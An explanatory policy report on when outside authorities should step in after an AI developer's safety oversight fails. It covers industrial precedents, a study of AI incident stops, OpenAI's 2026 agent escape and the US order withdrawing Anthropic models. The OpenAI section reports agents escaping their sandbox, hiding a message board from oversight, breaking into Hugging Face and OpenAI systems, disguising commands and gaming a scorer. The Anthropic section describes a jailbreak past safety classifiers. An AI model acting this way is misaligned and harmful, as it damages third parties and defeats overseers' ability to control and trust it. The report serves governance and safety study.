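# When an outsider should step in after an AI developer's safety oversight fails

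## What escalation and step-in rules have to decide

Escalation and step-in rules determine what happens when an organisation running something dangerous does not correct a safety problem itself. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have used such rules for decades. The rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are few and mostly new, although the companies building the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now run many AI agents on their own systems. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company account.

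Internal safety oversight consists of the people, monitoring systems and procedures a developer uses to detect and correct dangerous behaviour in its own models. Escalation means passing an unresolved problem to a body with more authority, inside or outside the company. An intervener is the outside party that acts, which may be a regulator, another public authority, or an evaluator with powers under a contract. Step-in means any act by an intervener that overrides the developer's decision, from ordering a test to suspending a model.

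### Where internal oversight breaks down

Oversight can break down at four points between a danger and its repair. First, a company may not detect the problem at all. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) cites the 2004 explosion at Grovepark Mills in Glasgow, where corroded underground pipes leaked liquefied petroleum gas into a basement that had no gas detector to sound an alarm. A developer is in the same position if its agents work on a server it doesn't monitor.

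Staff can also notice a warning and fail to understand it. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff saw high-pressure alarms and attributed them to a familiar problem, water collecting in the vent pipes. The pressure came from liquid methyl mercaptan, and the release killed four workers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, where engineers saw unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

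Sometimes a person recognises a danger but nobody acts on it. In American process plants, federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while the worker who notices the hazard has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge the authority to order one. But people with the authority to act do not always use it. Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of cases. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees a related weakness in AI developers' own safety policies. These policies list the test results that call for stricter safeguards, but other organisations cannot see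 how a developer goes from such a result to taking action.

A warning may reach the people responsible and still change nothing. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park. Passengers pulled the alarm, and when they saw no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Investigators published what had gone wrong. Ten years later, around 100 passengers fled a train at Clapham Common in much the same way, and the investigators listed the failure to apply the earlier lessons as a possible underlying factor.

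A rule that sets a deadline once somebody files a report can help only with this last kind of failure, and perhaps with reluctance to escalate if the developer faces a penalty for silence. It doesn't help with a danger that nobody has detected or understood. An outsider needs its own access to information inside the company to address that.

### The ladder of responses

More drastic interventions by an outsider generally require more operating knowledge. This is the practical knowledge needed to run, stop and restart a particular system without causing new harm.

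| Response | What the intervener does | Operating knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the developer that there is a problem | Almost none |
| Demand for information | Requires logs, documents or answers | Enough to ask for the right things |
| Outside expert | Sends a specialist to examine the system | The expert brings it |
| Ordered repair | Requires a correction, usually by a date | Little to demand a result, much more to prescribe a method or check the work |
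| Restriction | Limits who may use the system or what it may do | Enough to know what depends on the function it cuts off |
| Suspension | Halts the system | How to stop it safely, and what must be true before it restarts |
| Takeover | Runs the system or the company itself | All of it |

How much a regulator must know before suspending a machine's use depends on whether the machine is safe when stopped. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, though it let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". It could act before anyone had established the cause because an aircraft on the ground is safe. Restarting took a software change, new pilot training and a regulatory review, and the agency lifted the ban only after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before it flew again.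 Such a requirement is a resumption condition, meaning what someone must show before a stopped system may run again.

Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Shutting down the wrong equipment on a railway can also cause an accident. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes could not hold the train alone. The train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. The firefighters had done their job correctly, but nobody on the scene acted on the fact that the engine was helping to hold the train.

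An intervener that doesn't know enough to stop an AI system itself can order the operator to do it. Most safety law works this way, and for AI it may often be the only practical option. But whether the order works then depends on the skill and honesty of the company whose oversight has just failed.

Legal powers also vary in strength. When an American workplace inspector finds an imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to close the plant, because the inspector cannot. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable. European law on major industrial hazards goes further, requiring governments to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

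### Clock, threshold or judgement

Any response needs a trigger. Suppose a developer runs agents that take 10,000 actions an hour on its internal systems, and the software that screens those actions for danger goes down at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

A fixed time-based trigger requires a specified action if the developer hasn't made a specified repair or report by a deadline. If the rule allows 72 hours, the developer must restore the screening by nine on Thursday or suspend the agents. Everyone knows the deadline in advance, and no official needs to understand the software. But by then the agents will have taken 720,000 unscreened actions, and the rule allows the same three days whether they draft marketing copy or hold the passwords to the company's servers.

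A threshold trigger requires action when a measured quantity crosses a stated value. If the limit is 100,000 unscreened actions, the agents stop at seven on Monday evening. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues see merit in this because people choose the level calmly beforehand instead of in a panic. But the right level is hard to set. Mengesha points out that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm accumulate.

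A threshold also depends on a working measurement. In the Monday outage, if the screening software also does the counting, the count freezes at nine o'clock and never reaches the limit. Older industries dealt with this by treating a missing signal as a sign of danger. Chemical plants are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a train driver who ran over a warning detonator and saw no further signal had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

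Under discretionary judgement, an official decides by applying a general standard, such as "imminent danger", to the case. She might suspend the agents within the hour if she learns that they hold server passwords, or leave them running all week if they only draft marketing copy. A rule based on either number would not let her make this distinction. But someone has to tell her about the outage, and she has to understand the answers she gets. She may also find good grounds to act and still hold back, perhaps because the engineers promise a repair by evening. This is called forbearance, and it can be wise or just the easier choice.

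Drafters can combine discretion with a fixed trigger by using a backstop, which applies only if nobody has used their discretion by a deadline. The official may act at any time up to Thursday morning, and if she has done nothing by then, the suspension takes effect automatically. The difficult question is whether a decision to wait counts as using her discretion. If it does, she can prevent the automatic suspension by deciding to wait.

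### Perez's four dimensions of stopping

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it treats stopping a system as only an engineering problem. He divides the problem into four dimensions and applies them in turn to an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and AI agents.

Technical affordances are the physically possible ways to stop a system, including which parts someone can interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects. An AI agent has at least six sites where someone could intervene: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. None of them is sufficient on its own. If the provider stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. Cutting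 the power does not recall messages or payments the agent has already sent.

Interruption authority concerns who may stop what, under which conditions and over whose objection. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button in an emergency, but only trained operators may decide to shut down a refinery. With AI agents, the developer, the company that deploys them and the cloud operator each control part of the system, and Perez finds that no single actor has the capacity or the authority to stop all of it.

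He calls the evidence that justifies a stop the epistemic trigger. On the escalator it is a person visibly in trouble, and in the plant it is an instrument reading past a limit. For AI, the regulated firm mostly judges for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, and a capable agent might tamper with that evidence. The remaining dimension, epistemic standing, is about whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop. On the escalator a passer-by's knowledge counts, while almost all AI rules rely on the developer's.

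Deadlines fit this scheme awkwardly. A missed deadline shows that a repair has not been made but does not show that danger is present, so a legislator who makes a deadline the trigger has chosen to act on weaker proof. Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on time. They say control exists only where identifiable people can intervene while intervention can still change the outcome, and are held accountable if they fail to. By that definition, today's independent evaluators of AI do not have control, because they can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

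### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He took the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 edition, set aside 80 to develop his classification rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. Where their classifications differed, he decided the case himself or applied rules fixed beforehand. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

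In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The definition is strict, because a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, the case went down as "no stop", although the mall took its robots out of service within days. In the 241 cases with a stop, the cause was usually an institution:

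| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Among the 35 such incidents involving agentic systems, technology was the more common gap, missing in 30. This matters for step-in rules because a new legal power achieves little if nobody can carry out the order. However, only six of those 30 incidents involved software agents, and most involved vehicles and robots.

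These figures depend on uncertain judgments. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five. His conventions for settling disputed cases mostly worked against his thesis, and settling them the other way would raise the no-stop rate to about 86%. But the share of legal gaps is large partly because a rule classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap from the outset.

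The larger limitation is that the database records harms that became public. It rarely includes cases where a company quietly stopped a system in time, or unreported oversight lapses inside laboratories. The 80% therefore describes publicly reported harms and cannot be used as a failure rate for AI systems in general. The study also did not assess whether stopping the system would have been the right decision in each case.

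### What existing AI rules provide

Perez also examined forty instruments of AI governance: statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the requirements in the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law target a system in operation. The others suspend a service, end a licence or order a company to stop a violation.

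Public powers over running systems depend mostly on judgement. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese authorities may require a suspension "when necessary" after a serious incident. California's act sets a fixed deadline of 96 hours for a provider to revoke a customer's licence, but the trigger is a missing label on AI-generated content, not a danger. None of the seven fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

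Seven out of forty slightly overstates the scarcity, because thirteen of the forty are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting these laws as one would make it seven out of twenty-eight. Perez says his list is probably incomplete, and he included only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. The list therefore excludes general powers that a government can use against an AI company, including the export controls that the United States used against Anthropic in June 2026.

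## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: oversight failed and no outsider had a dedicated power to act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

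Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report included a dated list of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of AI models.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

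On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but the notes let them communicate. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that date, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

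On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it crashed. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and brought up a rebuilt server. The tests resumed on 7 July. Although responders had found the agents' message board in June, the managers in charge of incident response still did not know about it or see why it mattered.

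The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and built a new message board the same day. Their attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the attackers' access and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

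| Interval | Length | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| A team notices unauthorised internet access (about 26 May) to the alert of 27 June | 32 days | Staff saw the activity but did not understand its significance |
| Alert of 27 June to the server's shutdown on 5 July | 8 days | Staff identified the source but let the test continue |
| Server shutdown on 5 July to the restart of tests on 7 July | 2 days | Staff repaired the server, but their earlier warning signs had not reached managers |
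| Start of the attack on 11 July to the alert of 19 July | 8 days | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| Alert of 19 July to the link with Hugging Face on 20 July | 1 day | Staff had not connected the attack with their own tests |

The first sighting came 46 days before the attack. The decision of 27 June could fit two categories, because OpenAI reports the on-call advice but not the reasoning behind it. The staff may have understood the danger and tolerated it, or they may have seen only a test behaving oddly. A clearer duty to act would help in the first case, but in the second, someone would have had to explain to the staff what the messages meant.

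The restart of 7 July is easier to judge. OpenAI repaired the server without addressing the agents' tendency to look for ways around its limits, and the agents escaped again within about a day. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, devoted its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, to the incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel noted how quickly the agents replaced the message board that OpenAI had wiped. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

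### How fast a response would have had to be

The agents moved much faster than most repair deadlines. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On 19 July, the alert at OpenAI came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained further control over OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. A regulator's one-day deadline for repairs would have expired long after the agents had read those secrets.

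OpenAI has since adopted a much shorter deadline for itself. Its monitoring software checks the agents' written reasoning and actions, and a severe alert now summons staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This fixed time limit makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

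Whether the rule would have stopped the June test depends on what counts as a false alert. The responders had found real activity and a known source, but they might have called it harmless. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company reconstructed this afterward, knowing what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the test in response.

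### What Hugging Face and the investigators could do

Hugging Face could defend only its own systems. Perez notes that it stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It had no way to stop the agents at their source, and six days after it shut them out, they compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

No American authority had a dedicated power to stop them either. Perez finds that Congress has created no federal regime for halting AI systems, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give officials no power over a running system. An official might have been able to use a general power or get a court order, but would have needed to know about the tests, and the public did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until eight days after the attack ended. The best opportunity to intervene was before the restart on 7 July, when only OpenAI's staff had seen the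 warning signs. An outsider with a right to approve restarts would have had to find the June alert, which OpenAI's own managers had not connected to the other warning signs.

METR and Redwood investigated afterwards, at OpenAI's request. Their three investigators spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August, took no payment and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

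Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to find test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents had worked out how to produce the code that proved success, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had not built.

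The agents' attempts to fool the scorer also affected the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised which command it ran. The investigators found only small tests of this technique and no sign that it had hidden anything important, but they could not rule out more successful tampering. An official using the same records to decide on a suspension would have less time to examine this problem.

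### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the sightings in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its response or its planned repairs. The evidence for the timeline above on who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

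The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request what they wanted. OpenAI had locked away the main research model after the incident, so they could not run it to test how it would behave in other situations. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

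Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

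OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced their wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for independent scrutiny. The reader suggested that the law require an outside investigation once an incident passes a severity level set in advance.

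METR estimates that a fuller investigation would take weeks or months rather than six days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the limits of the OpenAI visit in arguing that evaluators should have standing access. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised such access, but better access alone would not have let METR or Redwood stop a test.

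### The Medicare portal

A second incident went unreported for longer. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

For the first six to ten weeks, depending on which day in August OpenAI found out, neither OpenAI nor the portal's operator noticed the access. OpenAI then knew about it for between 10 and 40 days before the government did. The company may have needed part of that time to establish what had happened, and the dates alone cannot show whether it delayed without good reason. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware could have shortened only this second period. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI or the operator to notice the access sooner.

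The delay also left the Australian government in a weaker position than Hugging Face, which had seen the attack and responded before anyone knew its source. A government that does not know about an intrusion cannot check what the agents did, fix the weakness or warn anyone whose information might be at risk.

### OpenAI's own pauses and restarts

OpenAI did stop work several times during the summer and autumn. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind the attack. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running.

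This took nine days, although OpenAI owned the models and knew its own systems. An outside authority could have ordered the same shutdown on the first day without knowing where the copies were, but it would have depended on OpenAI to find them. As of its August report, OpenAI was still building a tool to stop tests across all its systems by type of task or agent, and was still clarifying who had the right to stop dangerous activity and who could approve a restart.

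In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had stopped this training for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that restarting work with its models would depend on restrictions on their environment and network access, and on monitoring and review. The details would vary by type of work.

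OpenAI restarted the largest run two days after the reports came out. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers, had helped check the findings and suggest improvements. METR and Redwood had not assessed the repairs. OpenAI says that its internal safety group and a board committee reviewed them, but no law required an outsider's approval.

OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September the company had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked this broader pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training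 only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and are evidence that a developer sometimes restrains itself. But in September OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence, and it had been confident enough to restart on 7 July. Confidence is also hard for an outsider to check. An evaluator could more easily test a condition such as "no agent leaves the test environment during a specified series of attacks on its controls", though the agents might still find a route that the tests did not cover.

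### Investigations and lawsuits after the harm

In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

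On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is higher than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from raising concerns. The complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

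These are allegations, and the count of 80 does not measure how serious each case was. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, which gives the first point some support. But similar failures at other companies do not settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. NPR also reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

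California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms the public at large. It wants money and a court order against further conduct of this kind. The possibility of paying may make developers more careful, and the state's investigation has already uncovered a figure that the public did not have. But neither the lawsuit nor the investigation could interrupt the July attack. The state sued 126 days after the attack ended, when OpenAI had already shut down the research model behind most of it.

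An investigation that only establishes what happened leaves the developer's decisions in place, as does a payment for past harm, so neither counts as step-in. A court order could override OpenAI's decisions about future tests. But a judge who granted California's request would still have to decide which tests OpenAI may run and what precautions are sufficient, and OpenAI holds much of the knowledge needed to decide. In the same week as the lawsuit, a panel convened by California's governor proposed giving state officials an emergency shutdown power, CalMatters reported.

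## The United States order against Anthropic's models in June 2026: intervention by judgement alone

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government forced another developer, Anthropic, to withdraw its two newest models within a day. No law had been written for stopping an AI system, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology may go to foreign countries and foreign citizens. Officials judged this single case without a published threshold or a preset deadline, and acted about a day after hearing of the problem.

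The dispute was over a model's safeguards against misuse by customers. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's monitoring of its own systems had collapsed. Even so, the episode is the clearest American example of an outsider using only its own judgement to override an AI developer.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

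Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way past these safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government heard of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

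Accounts of Friday 12 June differ over how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of a national security concern. A source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models.

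The 90-minute deadline, set in a telephone demand, passed with the models still online. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, with an order that took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone. Neither account explains why officials chose 90 minutes.

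### The government's ground and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic and unnamed officials said the reason was the demonstrated way past Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the level set by Mythos, and that the government wanted its defences ready before a company released anything at that level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access, but had dismissed the flaw as isolated. A senior official called this "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export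 controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow because the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that nobody had shown it a case that led to harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

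Anthropic's later tests support the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little help. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail missing from its first statement. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Both pieces of evidence came through Anthropic, which ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report.

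On Friday afternoon, officials had a warning but not those comparisons. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and it concerned a type of model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. Officials might not have had proof of harm until an attack occurred. If the jailbreak had unlocked the model's full abilities, every hour of discussion would have helped attackers, and a public explanation would have shown them what to try.

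This justifies halting the models quickly and keeping some information from the public. It is a weaker reason for not telling Anthropic which finding worried the government. Anthropic already had Amazon's report, so it would have learned nothing dangerous from the answer. Officials also had time to explain once the models were offline.

The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since its users had no need to bypass safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted for them. An earlier dispute may explain it. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable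 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The jailbreak may have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

### An order the company could not follow as written

Under the export rules, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including some of Anthropic's own staff, but left American citizens free to use both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by cutting off everyone. The restriction could also extend to people who use the models through another company's software, according to the National Law Review article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

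The order's wording was also a poor match for the danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, but the order did not bar him. It stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't apply the order just to the people it covered. Officials may have understood this, since they had demanded the removal of both models earlier that day. They may have used export control because it was the most readily available legal power that would achieve that removal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground".

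### What an intervener with operating knowledge might have done

Such an intervener could first have run Amazon's prompts on weaker models to learn whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, has staff who can do this. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention anyone consulting CAISI before the order.

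The intervener would then have had several remedies to choose from:

| Remedy | Could Anthropic apply it on 12 June? | Effect on the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Bar foreign nationals only | No | Leaves it open to American users |
| Withdraw Fable 5 from everyone | Yes, within hours | Closes it |
| Divert more coding requests to a weaker model | Probably | Likely to block much of it, along with harmless work |
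| Train a classifier against the specific technique | No, this came later in June | Blocks over 99% of attempts, by Anthropic's count |

Diverting requests looks the most promising for the first few days. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could set its classifiers to block a wider or narrower range of requests. Programmers would have received weaker answers to some harmless questions, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. Nobody has published a test of how well this would have worked.

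A well-informed official might still have ordered a full withdrawal that Friday, because Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was serious and a partial restriction depends on the developer to apply it properly. Taking a model offline also does no direct physical damage, although Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies who had relied on the models.

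Knowledge would have mattered more in setting the conditions for the models' return. In the first days, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken and that no known technique prevents this. If the reports are right, the government first set a condition that no developer could meet.

### How the models came back

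Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Access now depended on a user's employer, which Anthropic could check. Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

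He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, by the company's own figures. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders can do little to check this. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

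Commerce Secretary Lutnick decided when the evidence was sufficient. In his letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, he also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. These promises went well beyond repairing one jailbreak. Anthropic's account does not mention the government asking for a 99% success rate or any other figure.

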